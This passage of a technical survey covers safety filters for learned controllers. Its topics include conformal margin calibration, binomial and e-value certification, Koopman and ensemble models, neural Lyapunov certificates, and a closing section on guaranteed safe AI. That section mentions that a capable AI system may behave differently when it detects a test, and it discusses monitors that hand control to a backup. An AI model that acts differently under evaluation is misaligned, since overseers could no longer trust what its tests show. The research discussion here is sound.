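The filter can cause the same problem even if the underlying policy stays fixed, because a new margin changes the filter's corrections. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The safe set is $x\ge0$, the model is $\dot x=u$, and the true system is $\dot x=-(1+x)u$, so the model has the sign of the action's effect wrong.

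During calibration the controller always applies $u=-0.3$, which moves the real system away from the boundary. With starting points between 0 and 1 and runs of two seconds, the margin that covers 90 percent of runs is about 1.34. With $\alpha=0.5$, the filter then requires

$$u\ge1.34-0.5x .$$

Such a positive action moves the state away from the boundary in the model but towards it in reality. Even from $x=1$, the system leaves the safe set after about 0.6 seconds, and the error exceeds the margin in every run.

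Two other papers describe the same difficulty. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of adaptive cruise control, notes that using a newly calculated margin in the filter changes the distribution of episodes, so the designer needs fresh calibration data or another bound. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that exchangeability can fail when the calibration data contain no recovery actions like the filter's.

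### Updating the margin

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the guarantee by changing the margin gradually. In each round, they collect fresh trajectories with the current margin $m_{\text{old}}$ and calculate the calibrated value $q$. The next margin must satisfy

$$m_{\text{new}}\ge q+\kappa\,|m_{\text{new}}-m_{\text{old}}| ,$$

where $\kappa$ bounds how much the largest error in an episode can change per unit change in the margin. If the old margin is 2, $q=1.5$ and $\kappa=0.3$, the new margin is about 1.62. Calculating $\kappa$ requires Lipschitz constants for the true dynamics, the model and the policy, and the resulting bound grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

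One test used a simulated robot in a maze of 17 obstacles, with a target coverage of 90 percent of runs. Calibrating once covered 66.8 percent, recalibrating in each round without the correction covered 87.2 percent, and the corrected method covered 99.8 percent. The robot stayed safe in every run with all three methods, so the test doesn't show that higher coverage made it safer.

Adaptive conformal inference does not need the Lipschitz constants because it reacts to each error as it occurs. A simple version with a step size $s$ raises the margin by $0.95s$ after a miss, when the shortfall exceeds the margin, and lowers it by $0.05s$ otherwise. One miss raises the margin as much as 19 successes lower it, so over a long run about 5 percent of steps are misses. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply a related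 rule to a filter that switches between a task policy and a safer one. Their rule adjusts the percentile instead of the margin.

Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft safety guarantee. With a step size of 0.01 and an initial level of 5 percent, the theorem allows the miss rate over the first 1,000 steps to differ from its target by almost ten percentage points. It also doesn't limit when the misses occur, so they could all happen close to an obstacle.

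### A linear model in more coordinates

Kushwaha and Biron measured what happens to a calibrated margin when reinforcement learning changes the policy. Their filter uses a Koopman model, which describes a nonlinear system with linear equations by adding coordinates. Consider

$$x_1'=0.9\,x_1,\qquad x_2'=0.8\,x_2+x_1^2 ,$$

where a prime marks the next value. With $z_3=x_1^2$ as an extra coordinate, the second equation becomes $x_2'=0.8x_2+z_3$, and the new coordinate follows $z_3'=0.81z_3$. All the equations are now linear. For most systems no finite list of extra coordinates makes the model exact, so the designer chooses a list and fits matrices $A$ and $B$ to data:

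$$z_{t+1}\approx Az_t+Bu_t .$$

Kushwaha and Biron built $z$ from the original coordinates, a constant, and up to 256 bump-shaped functions centred on typical states. Because $z$ includes the original coordinates, a limit on position or height is linear in $z$, which makes the discrete-time barrier condition linear in the action. The filter is therefore still a quadratic program, and it relaxes a condition only if no available action satisfies all the conditions.

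A shortfall larger than the margin is harmless if the chosen action satisfies the condition by enough to absorb the excess. A policy that stays far from the constraints can therefore be safe even with poor coverage, but one that operates at the boundary needs coverage at almost every step.

### Why coverage fell from 95 percent to 3 percent

The experiments included six tasks with a cart-pole or a quadrotor and two with simulated runners, Walker and HalfCheetah, that had to stay within a speed limit. Kushwaha and Biron first collected data, as is common, by running a trained policy with a little random noise added to its actions. They set each margin to cover 95 percent of the measured errors. Coverage was between 94 and 96 percent on new episodes of the same policy but much lower on other trained policies, and it fell further the more their actions differed from those of the collection policy.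 The table shows the median and lowest coverage among the trained policies, in percent, before and after the researchers increased the noise.

| Task | Median, weak noise | Median, strong noise | Lowest, weak noise | Lowest, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, stabilisation | 72% | 96% | 3% | 18% |
| Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 54% | 88% | 18% | 39% |
| Quadrotor 3D, stabilisation | 80% | 96% | 10% | 85% |
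| Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 31% | 93% | 15% | 78% |
| Walker | 23% | 64% | 7% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 53% | 0% | 2% |

The cause was too little independent variation in the actions. In the quadrotor data, only about 3 percent of the variance in the actions was independent of the state. The scalar system from the earlier sections gives an extreme case. If the controller always applies $u=-0.7x$, every measurement satisfies $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t$. The true model $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$ fits these data perfectly, but so does $x_{t+1}=-0.2x_t-u_t$, in which the action has the wrong sign. Both models also fit held-out data from the same controller.

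The fitted 3D quadrotor model had errors of this kind. Its estimates of how strongly the four motors affect vertical speed were off by +37, +352, +92 and −238 percent. Because of the −238 percent error, the model predicted that more thrust from that motor would push the quadrotor down. Coverage near the collection policy was still close to its target.

Increasing the noise from 0.02 to 0.3, in units scaled to the action range, reduced the errors in these estimates to between −25 and +12 percent. As the table shows, this largely restored coverage on the quadrotors but not on the runners, probably because the chosen coordinates describe contact with the ground poorly. Strong noise also makes the system more likely to lose control during data collection. This does no harm in simulation, where all these experiments took place, but on a real quadrotor the designer would have to make the data collection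 safe.

Recalibrating the margins was a poor substitute for improving the model. When Kushwaha and Biron kept the weakly excited model and measured the errors on the new policy's own episodes, coverage recovered, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13. In one case the altitude margin exceeded the largest correction the motors could make in a single step.

For the runners, the filter also had to adapt its margin during training. With a fixed margin, the share of steps above the speed limit rose from 2.4 to 31.9 percent on Walker and from 0 to 72.3 percent on HalfCheetah.

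### Tests with a heavier quadrotor

With the better models and a penalty on corrections to prevent action aliasing, the main learner violated no constraint that had a barrier condition when tested under nominal conditions on the six cart-pole and quadrotor tasks. On the 3D quadrotor, it still broke limits on speed, angle and rotation rate, which had no barrier condition, in 6.3 percent of steps when stabilising and 12.6 percent when tracking. Adding a Lagrange multiplier for the total cost removed these violations.

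Kushwaha and Biron then changed the simulated quadrotor without adjusting the filter to match. The table gives the percentage of 3D quadrotor stabilisation episodes that violated a constraint the filter is meant to enforce.

| Training method | Nominal | 5% heavier | 5% lighter | Extra downward force, 3% of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 0 | 100 | 26 | 0 |
| Unconstrained | 3 | 100 | 61 | 18 |
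| Reward penalty for violations | 0 | 65 | 0 | 1 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The heavier quadrotor was also unsafe in every tracking episode with the filter. Its thrust could go only 10 percent above or below the nominal quadrotor's hover thrust, so 5 percent more weight used up half of the available upward correction.

The researchers tested whether the Koopman model caused the failures by replacing it in the filter with the benchmark's own equations for the nominal quadrotor. These equations predicted the barrier values 10 to 1,000 times more accurately under nominal conditions. The heavier quadrotor still broke the altitude limit in every 3D episode. For the lighter one, the more accurate model reduced unsafe stabilisation episodes from 26 to 4 percent. The Koopman approximation therefore did not cause the heavier quadrotor's failures, which suggests that limited thrust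 did. However, the replacement model still assumed the nominal mass, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the wrong mass from that of limited thrust.

### A binomial test on fresh episodes

Each margin produces its own distribution of errors, so Kushwaha and Biron test the complete system instead of trying to prove that the margin covers the errors. After training, they freeze the policy and fix everything about the test in advance, including a 5 percent acceptable risk per episode, a 5 percent error probability for the test, and a list of margins from large to small. Then they proceed as follows.

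1. Run a fixed number of fresh episodes with the largest margin and count the unsafe ones.
2. Calculate how likely so few unsafe episodes would be if the true risk were exactly 5 percent.
3. If this probability is at most 5 percent, the margin passes. Repeat the test with the next smaller margin and new episodes.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last margin that passed.

If a system has a 5 percent risk of being unsafe in each episode, 200 episodes will include ten unsafe ones on average. The chance of four or fewer is 2.6 percent, and of five or fewer 6.2 percent, so a margin passes if at most four episodes are unsafe. The limit is one for 100 episodes and eight for 300.

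Testing several margins does not increase the error probability. The procedure can choose a margin that is too risky only if the first such margin on its list passes the test, which happens with a probability of at most 5 percent. The proof only requires the episodes to be independent. It assumes nothing about the model, and the steps within an episode may depend on each other in any way.

The researchers tested 80 policies, five for each pairing of two learning algorithms with eight tasks, using 300 episodes per margin. The procedure certified 68 of them. In 200 further episodes for each certified policy, the highest share of unsafe episodes for any policy was 4 percent. The 12 rejected policies all came from one algorithm on three quadrotor tasks. Some had a true risk of about 7 percent and were correctly rejected. Others had a risk of about 3 percent, which was too close to the limit for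 300 episodes to show whether they met it.

For the main learner, the cart-pole and quadrotor policies passed even with a margin of zero, because they rarely came close to a constraint. The runners stayed near the speed limit and needed one to four times the calibrated margin. This reduced Walker's average return from 2,546 to 318, because the certified policies stayed safe largely by moving slowly.

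The order of the list matters too. On the cart-pole, the largest margin made the barrier conditions impossible to satisfy together, so every policy failed on the first attempt. A second list, starting from a smaller margin, certified all 20 policies on fresh episodes. Because the researchers chose the second list after seeing the first one fail, the error probability across both attempts is up to 10 percent.

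The test also works for policies trained without a filter. It certified 78 of 120 such policies when they ran without a filter, and 114 after the researchers added one. But the test cannot correct a bad filter. In one navigation task, a robot had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall. A filter that looks one step ahead cannot plan that maneuver. The main learner was unsafe in 26 percent of episodes, and none of its five policies passed at any margin.

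A certificate covers one fixed controller in one environment with one distribution of starting states. It does not apply during training, and a test on a dry road gives no guarantee for a wet one. The designer can include wet roads in the test, but the certificate then limits only the average risk. Kushwaha and Biron did this by randomly assigning each episode either nominal conditions or one of five perturbations. The procedure certified 19 of 20 quadrotor policies. On the 3D quadrotor, it selected margins two to eight times the calibrated value, which reduced unsafe episodes with the heavier vehicle from 100 percent to between 0 and 16 percent. Earlier intervention could thus overcome much of the thrust problem. A 16 percent failure rate with the heavier vehicle is compatible with a certified limit of 5 percent on average risk, because that vehicle appears in only a sixth of the episodes.

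The paper replaces two earlier versions that presented conformal safety theorems for whole episodes. Those theorems assumed exchangeability, so Kushwaha and Biron withdrew them after an audit. They also withdrew a claim of zero violations on the cart-pole, where a corrected evaluation of the earlier learner showed violations in about 14 percent of steps.

### Tests that can run continuously

The binomial test requires the designer to fix the number of episodes in advance. A designer who checks the results after every episode and stops as soon as they look good will certify unsafe systems too often. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses a test that stays valid however often the designer checks the results. An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1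 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that a candidate margin is too small, meaning that the next shortfall exceeds it with probability at least $p$ at every step.

The evidence against this hypothesis starts at $E_0=1$ and changes after each step according to

$$E_{t+1}=E_t\,\big[1+\lambda(p-Z_t)\big],$$

where $Z_t$ is 1 if the shortfall exceeded the candidate margin and 0 otherwise. With $p=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the evidence grows by 5 percent after a step within the margin and falls by 45 percent after an exceedance. If the margin really is too small, $E$ behaves like the money of a gambler in a game that is fair or worse. A result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the gambler ever has 20 times the initial stake to 1 in 20. The test therefore certifies the margin when $E$ reaches 20, with an error probability of 5 percent. This takes 62 steps without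 an exceedance, and each exceedance costs about 12 more.

The test does not require the shortfalls to be independent or to come from a fixed distribution, so the filter can change its margin while the test is running. The controller starts with a large fallback margin, tests a list of smaller ones in parallel, and uses the smallest that qualifies.

But a certificate shows only that the risk was below $p$ at some moment during the test. To use the margin now, the controller must bound how much the risk may have risen since. Trakas and colleagues calculate this bound from the changes in state and action and from a limit on how fast the disturbances can change. The controller uses the margin only if $p$ plus this bound is at most the allowed risk $p_0$. As old certificates become less useful, the controller starts new tests, each with a smaller share of the total error probability than the last.

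The designer must know the limits in this calculation and supply a fallback margin that always covers the error and always leaves a safe action. Like other worst-case margins, this fallback is hard to provide when the actuators are limited.

In a simulated maze, the researchers ran 200 trials for each setting, with an allowed risk of 0.30 per step. Their e-value method never used a margin whose estimated risk exceeded this limit. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded it at least once in 99.5 percent of trials, and a quantile-tracking method did so in 65.5 percent, but these two methods are designed only to control a long-run average. The best version of the e-value method reduced the average margin by 48 percent compared with the fallback and shortened the journey from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds.

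An allowed risk of 0.30 per step is very high for a safety application. An exceedance does not necessarily take the robot out of the safe set, but the theorem for whole runs must cover the case where it does. With the best version's settings, the theorem's bound on the probability of leaving the set reaches 100 percent within five steps of the first possible certificate. Certifying a much lower risk requires much more data. For a risk of 0.001 per step and an error probability of 5 percent, the test needs about 3,000 consecutive steps without an exceedance, even with the most favourable $\lambda$.

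### Keeping several candidate models

A sudden gust can push a drone into a wall before such a test has gathered enough evidence. *LBA-CBF*, by AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), describes a look-back filter that reacts within a few steps. It stores a large bank of models with different values for unknown quantities such as wind and payload. At each step, every model predicts the latest movement, and the filter adds up each model's squared errors over a short window. The filter keeps all models whose total is within a chosen tolerance of the best, and looks for an action that meets the barrier condition for each of them. As the tolerance increases from zero, the set of kept models grows from the best-fitting one to the whole bank.

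The safety proof requires the bank to contain a cautious model, one that does not overestimate how well the real system satisfies the barrier condition under any action. The filter must keep this model, and some action must satisfy all the resulting conditions. For higher-order barriers, a change in the dynamics must also not by itself make any of the intermediate functions negative. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that some tolerance is large enough to keep the cautious model, but the controller cannot calculate it, so they chose the tolerance by experiment.

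Recent data may also fail to identify the cautious model. Suppose the models in the bank have maximum decelerations from 3 to 8 m/s² and the vehicle has braked only gently. All the models then predict its motion equally well. A filter that keeps them all limits the vehicle to what is safe with the weakest brakes, but one that picks a single model may pick the one with the strongest brakes.

In the main simulation, a quadrotor 30 percent heavier than its nominal model assumed had to fly through five gates while the wind reversed three times. The filter used 11,341 models and a 0.1-second window. With it, the quadrotor reached the goal safely from all 26 starting points, as it did with a filter that knew the true parameters. Three adaptive methods succeeded in 62 to 88 percent of runs, and a worst-case filter kept the quadrotor safe but never got it to the goal. The adaptive methods were at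 a disadvantage because they did not model the payload's effect on the controls. Their collisions all followed moments when no action met the barrier conditions and the program applied the unfiltered command. Even with 26 successes in 26 runs, the filter's true failure rate could be as high as about 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Larger tolerances kept the quadrotor further from obstacles. On the original and randomly altered courses, the median closest distance was 16.7 cm with a tolerance of zero and 26.7 cm with the largest tolerance tested.

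On a real Crazyflie quadrotor flying in wind from a fan, the filter compared 250,000 models and kept the barrier function nonnegative in all eight flights past an obstacle. The same filter with a fixed model violated the constraint in six of eight flights. The quadrotor also stayed safe when the researchers released a swinging payload in mid-flight. A small race car planned its motion with the best of 10,000 tyre models and completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones. The same controller with a fixed model crashed in both tests. All the hardware runs used a tolerance of zero, so they demonstrate fast adaptation but do not test the more cautious version, which keeps several models at once.

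## When the simulator or the certificate is itself learned

A designer who lacks trusted equations for a system can train one neural network to predict its motion and another to serve as the Lyapunov or barrier function. This certificate may satisfy its condition at every tested state, at every state of the learned model, or at every state of the real system. Testing states takes little compute but can miss violations between them. Proving the condition for the whole learned model requires a verification program, and extending the proof to the real system also requires a bound on the model's prediction error.

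### A soft barrier on a learned generative model

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, train a policy, a barrier function and a learned generative model together. The learned generative model predicts the next state as a mean plus random noise, and neural networks fitted to real trajectories supply both parts. The barrier is "soft" because it limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state without ruling it out. Written in terms of $h$, it must satisfy

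$$h\le1\ \text{everywhere},\qquad h\le0\ \text{on unsafe states},\qquad h(x_0)\ge1-p,\qquad \mathbb E\big[h(x_{t+1})\mid x_t\big]\ge h(x_t).$$

Then $1-h$ is never negative and never rises on average, like the gambler's money in the previous section. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most $p$. Since $1-h$ is at least 1 on every unsafe state, a run of the learned generative model becomes unsafe with probability at most $p$. Suppose a robot moves one metre left or right with equal probability, crashes at position 0 and stops permanently at position 10. The function $h=x/10$ meets all four conditions. If the robot starts at position 9, the bound is $p=0.1$, which is exactly the chance of a crash.

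Checking the last condition requires sampling several possible next states from the same state, which the learned generative model can do. The algorithm also computes how each policy parameter affects the barrier conditions in the model, and uses this to train the policy to lower its bound.

The bound extends to the real system only in the limit of unlimited data. The proof assumes that the recorded trajectories cover the whole state space and that $h$ satisfies its conditions exactly. Training does not ensure that $h$ does so, because the loss function averages the conditions over samples, and satisfying them by a wide margin at one state can offset a violation at another. In the experiments, $h$ sometimes fell along a trajectory when it should have held steady or risen.

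With finite data, Wang and colleagues measure the largest gap between simulated and real trajectories, enlarge the unsafe region by that amount and retrain $h$. They then report the lowest value of $h$ along sampled trajectories as a practical bound. This bound would be wrong if a larger gap occurred too rarely to appear in the samples. The table compares their method with two algorithms for CMDPs, using 500 simulated test runs per task and averaging over five training runs.

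| Task | State variables | Safe runs, soft barrier | Reported lower bound | Safe runs, PPO-Lagrangian | Safe runs, FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy 2D system | 2 | 99.9% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 100% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 84.2% |
| Rocket landing | 13 | 100% | 89.9% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Drone flight | 13 | 100% | 93.2% | 100% | 91% |

On three of the four tasks, one of the other algorithms earned more reward. The rocket and drone tests were narrow, since every run started within 0.1 length units of a single point. The method assumes smooth dynamics, which excludes walking robots because their feet strike the ground. The bound also doesn't apply during training, when the learned generative model may still be badly wrong.

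### Staying where the learned model is reliable

Learned models tend to fail in states unlike their training data, so a filter can avoid unfamiliar states as well as dangerous ones. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) judge how familiar a state is by using an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data. Where the networks disagree, the data do not determine how the system moves. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, repeats four steps.

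1. Train the ensemble on all recorded transitions.
2. Train a filter inside the ensemble until it passes a test there.
3. Train the task policy through this filter, partly in the ensemble and partly on the real system.
4. Add the new real data, which reduces the disagreement and lets the next filter permit more.

This is the same cycle that Berkenkamp and colleagues used with Gaussian processes, but without a nominal model, an initial safe policy or a proof. The filter has no explicit $h$. At each state, a network outputs a vector of length between 0 and 1. Its direction determines which side of the action range stays available, and its length determines how much of the range the filter forbids. At least one action always remains available, but it may be unsafe.

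The filter network learns by reinforcement learning. It earns 1 for every step that is both safe and familiar, and $-1/(1-\gamma)$ for leaving that region, which ends the run. If $Q$ is its expected discounted reward, the expected number of steps before leaving is at least

$$\log_\gamma\frac{1-(1-\gamma)Q}{2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a value of 90 out of a possible 100 implies at least 298 steps. This bound applies to the ensemble and requires an accurate $Q$. Eisele and colleagues state that safety transfers to the real system only as far as the ensemble is accurate throughout the region it classifies as familiar. Networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction, as simulators with a shared error do.

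Eisele and colleagues tested the algorithm on a cart-pole that had to reach a goal at its physical limit, and on Walker, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables. Over ten training runs per task, it caused at least 100 times fewer failures than three other methods. On the cart-pole, no run had more than one failure. The same model-based learner without a filter earned more reward on both tasks. Performance on Walker also stopped improving early, which they attribute to the difficulty of enlarging the familiar region in many dimensions. The method needs an initial set of real data, which someone has to collect safely.

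*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the explicit barrier condition. The method first trains an ensemble on a million recorded transitions and forces its predictions to be linear in the action, so that it fits the standard filter. The filter then checks the barrier condition at a next state shifted by a multiple of the predicted uncertainty, and relaxes the condition if no action satisfies it. On Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, three simulated runners with speed limits, the method earned rewards comparable to those of three CMDP algorithms and had fewer violations, though it did not eliminate them.

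The margin has two weaknesses. Its formula averages the noise that each network predicts but ignores how much the networks' mean predictions differ, so the margin may not grow in unfamiliar states. The formula also subtracts the uncertainty from every coordinate of the predicted state. This is cautious for a minimum height, but for a speed limit it makes the prediction look safer, because the danger is that the true speed is higher than predicted.

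Vignola and colleagues do have a proof for their method of sampling dynamics models from a Gaussian process. If $\zeta$ is the permitted distance between the closest sample and the real dynamics, the proof tightens the budget by

$$\frac{\zeta\sqrt q\,T^2c_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

where $q$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the length of an episode, $c_{\max}$ the largest cost per step and $\sigma$ the size of the random noise. For two state variables, 100 steps, costs up to 1 and noise of 0.1, limiting the tightening to one unit of cost requires $\zeta\approx0.000007$. The number of sampled models needed to come that close is far above the minimum given earlier.

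Unlike most algorithms, theirs explores by requiring each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, rather than by rewarding visits to uncertain states. It stops once no safe policy can meet this requirement. At that point the model is accurate wherever a safe policy might go. In two simulated swing-up tasks, the algorithm met its cost limit in every episode. A version that enforced the limit only for the average prediction violated it in both tasks.

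### Video models and diffusion planners

Some dangers are hard to express in positions and speeds. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) consider a robot arm that must not spill the contents of an open bag. They train a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how actions change it. A classifier trained on labelled examples identifies the latent states that are failures. They then use reinforcement learning to approximate the reachability function $W$ in the latent space, and a filter overrides actions that would make a failure unavoidable.

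The filter can only avoid failures that the latent state represents. If two images look alike but the bag in one is heavier, the model may give them the same latent state and the same safety value. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) also counts states with high model uncertainty as failures, as Dyna-SAuR does.

Barrier functions can also correct a planner that generates whole trajectories. A diffusion planner starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a plausible trajectory remains. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) imposes a barrier condition on each step, which governs how the plan changes during denoising, not how the robot moves. Suppose a waypoint starts one metre inside an obstacle and each step must remove at least a tenth of the remaining violation. After 50 steps,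 the waypoint may still be 5 mm inside, so the condition must require slightly more correction to bring it out completely. Even then, the proof covers only the points of the plan, and a car may be unable to follow a plan whose points all avoid the obstacle.

### Searching for counterexamples

Training a network to be a Lyapunov function means penalising violations at sampled states, which can miss small regions where the condition fails. For the scalar system with $g=1.2$, $V=x^2$ decreases only when $|x|<5$. If a designer wrongly proposes the region $|x|\le5.05$, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 random states from it all pass the test. A search for the worst state would find a violation such as $x=5.02$, where the next state is 5.024 and $V$ increases.

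Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, build this search into training. Their learner adjusts a controller and a network $V$ to reduce

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\max\{0,-V(x_i)\}+\max\{0,\dot V(x_i)\}\Big)+V(0)^2,$$

which is zero when $V$ meets every Lyapunov condition at the samples. The controller starts as the linear one from the linearised model, since random starting values rarely lead to a good controller, while $V$ can start at random. A second program, the falsifier, then searches the whole region for a state where $V\le0$ or $\dot V\ge0$. Any such counterexample joins the training samples, and the cycle repeats until the falsifier finds none.

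The falsifier uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities. It may report a state that only nearly violates the conditions, which adds an unnecessary training sample. When it reports no violation, none exists outside a tiny ball around the goal, which the search excludes for numerical reasons. The result is therefore a proof, but only for the equations of motion that the designer supplied. Chang and colleagues report larger certified regions than linear or sum-of-squares methods on problems such as landing a drone and balancing a jointed robot. They enlarge the region further with a training term that penalizes steep increases in $V$ away from the goal.

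The exhaustive search for counterexamples is slow. *PolarNet* (2026) notes that other methods instead follow the gradient towards larger violations. This speeds up training, but it can miss counterexamples, so a separate verifier has to check the final network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* treats $V$ as a candidate from any method, learned or not, and verifies it afterwards.

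*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that gives an idea of the current scale for learned dynamics. The system is a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables. A small network approximates the equations of motion, and two more serve as the controller and $V$. Competitors must verify the Lyapunov conditions on randomly chosen rings $c_1<V(x)<c_2$. Success would establish stability for the learned model, but would not show how closely that model matches the quadrotor's equations or a real quadrotor.

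### From the learned model to the real system

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, learn the dynamics as well as the controller and $V$, and prove stability for the unknown system itself. Any such proof has to bound the prediction error at states with no data. Suppose the policy is fixed, the network's error at every measured state is at most $e$, and every state is within a distance $\tau$ of a measured one. If $L_f$ and $L_{\hat f}$ are Lipschitz constants of the real dynamics and the network, the error anywhere is at most

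$$D=e+(L_f+L_{\hat f})\,\tau .$$

Suppose $D$ bounds the error in the learned model's dynamics. If a verifier proves that $\dot V<-\|\nabla V\|D$ in the learned model, $V$ also falls on the real system. Designers can calculate the network's Lipschitz constant, but $L_f$, the Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics, has to come from knowledge of the machine. As with a constant disturbance, the condition usually fails very close to the goal, so the proof shows convergence only to a small neighbourhood of it.

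The amount of data needed is another obstacle. If each state variable ranges from 0 to 1 and $\tau=0.05$, a regular grid needs 225 measurements for two variables and about 240 million for six. Even with that many measurements, $D$ is at least 0.5 when both constants equal 5. The grid also has to include states that an untested controller might be unable to leave safely. Knowing the system's structure reduces these demands, as in the scalar example.

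### Certificates trained along with the policy

Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aim for no safety violations during training. They start with a safe policy that earns almost no reward and no knowledge of the dynamics. Their algorithm learns an ensemble of dynamics models and a barrier function $h$, and searches the certified region, where $h\ge0$, for states from which a predicted next state has $h<0$. As the region grows, the policy can explore more of it. In simulated tasks with two to four state variables, the algorithm had no safety violations, while earlier methods had hundreds before reaching decent rewards. The safety argument assumes that the ensemble's predictions cover the real next state, and the gradient-based search can miss states that violate the barrier condition.

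In *NLBAC*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025) train a barrier certificate alongside the policy when the designer cannot supply one. A neural network predicts the rate of change of the state, and a numerical solver uses this to compute the next state. Because errors build up over long predictions, the algorithm predicts only a short way ahead. They prove that, under their idealised policy updates, the set of states the policy keeps safe can only grow. The practical algorithm enforces the certificate through penalties on sampled states, so the proof does not rule out violations by the trained networks.

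A network's structure can guarantee part of a certificate regardless of how training turns out. Derajić represents a reachability function as a known constraint function minus a learned correction that cannot be negative. For the vehicle approaching the wall, this gives $h=p-\kappa(p,v)$ with $\kappa\ge0$, so $h$ never marks a position beyond the wall as safe. The correct $\kappa$ is the braking distance. If the network predicts 8 m where the vehicle needs 10 m to stop, the vehicle will crash from some states that $h$ marks as safe. The method improved collision avoidance on real ground and aerial robots. A version that generates its training data by tree search produces barrier candidates for systems with up to 13 state variables.

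### Value functions read as barriers

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can produce a barrier function if the only task is to stay safe. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) give a reward of 1 for every safe step and end the run when the system enters an unsafe state. Let $J^*(x)$ be the best achievable discounted reward from $x$ in a deterministic system. It equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ if some policy can stay safe forever, but only $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ if failure is certain after $k$ steps whatever the policy does.

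Suppose every doomed state fails within $H$ steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=10$, doomed states have values of at most 9.6 and safe ones have a value of 100. Any threshold $R$ between these makes $h=J^*-R$ a barrier function. A learned estimate also works if its error stays below

$$\frac{\gamma^H}{2(1-\gamma)}\approx45$$

at every state. This looks generous, but it depends on doomed states failing quickly. If failure can take 460 steps, the permitted error is about 0.5.

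Tan and colleagues trained networks on a cart-pole and tested whether the barrier conditions held at random states. One network's policy earned a reward of 493 out of a possible 500, but its barrier conditions held at only 48 percent of the states. High reward shows that the policy avoids failure from the states it visits, but a barrier function must also classify states that a good policy never enters. Limiting the network's output to the possible range of values raised the share to 75 percent. Training the network directly on known unsafe states also helped.

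Even the best barrier function did not keep a random policy safe in every one of 100 test episodes. Tan and colleagues describe their check as a statistical argument, not a formal proof, which they consider impossible for a system known only through samples. Learning the barrier from scratch may also require many failures. For three simulated walking robots, they avoided new failures by training on recorded data. Data from random actions worked best for two of the robots, probably because they contained more of the mistakes the barrier has to recognise.

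He and colleagues extend the idea so that the filter needs no model when it runs. They learn a function of both state and action that satisfies

$$Q_h(x,u)=\min\Big\{h_0(x),\ \max_{u'}Q_h(x',u')\Big\},$$

where $h_0\ge0$ describes the acceptable states and $x'$ is the next state. An action is safe if $Q_h(x,u)\ge0$, so the filter can compare actions without predicting their results. Every exact solution that is nonnegative for at least one state and action gives a valid safe set, and the largest solution gives the largest set. Reinforcement learning with neural networks may not converge to any solution, and this version has no safety guarantee. A second version learns from an expert controller that is already safe. It keeps the guarantee if the learning error has a known bound, because the designer can then tighten the constraints accordingly.

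### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of proof from individual machines to general AI systems. Their approach needs a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the braking example, the equations of motion are the world model, $p\ge0$ is the specification, and the invariance proof for $h$ serves as the verifier. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm.

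The paper makes this proposal because tests cover only the situations that somebody tries, and a capable system may meet new ones or behave differently when it detects a test. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants must give quantitative evidence that the risk is low, and the paper argues that powerful AI should meet a similar standard. People can also check a proof without trusting or understanding the system that produced it.

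In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that no adequate world model exists for the threats that matter most. For instance, predicting whether a new molecule will harm people would require a far more detailed model of human biology than any available, as well as measurements of initial conditions that nobody can make. A proof based on a simplified model would be mathematically valid but might have little bearing on the real world.

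Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to predict everything. It can allow a range of outcomes where knowledge is incomplete, and it only has to cover the task at hand, such as running a power grid. AI systems could help write the model in a form that people can inspect. While the system runs, a monitor could compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup when they diverge.

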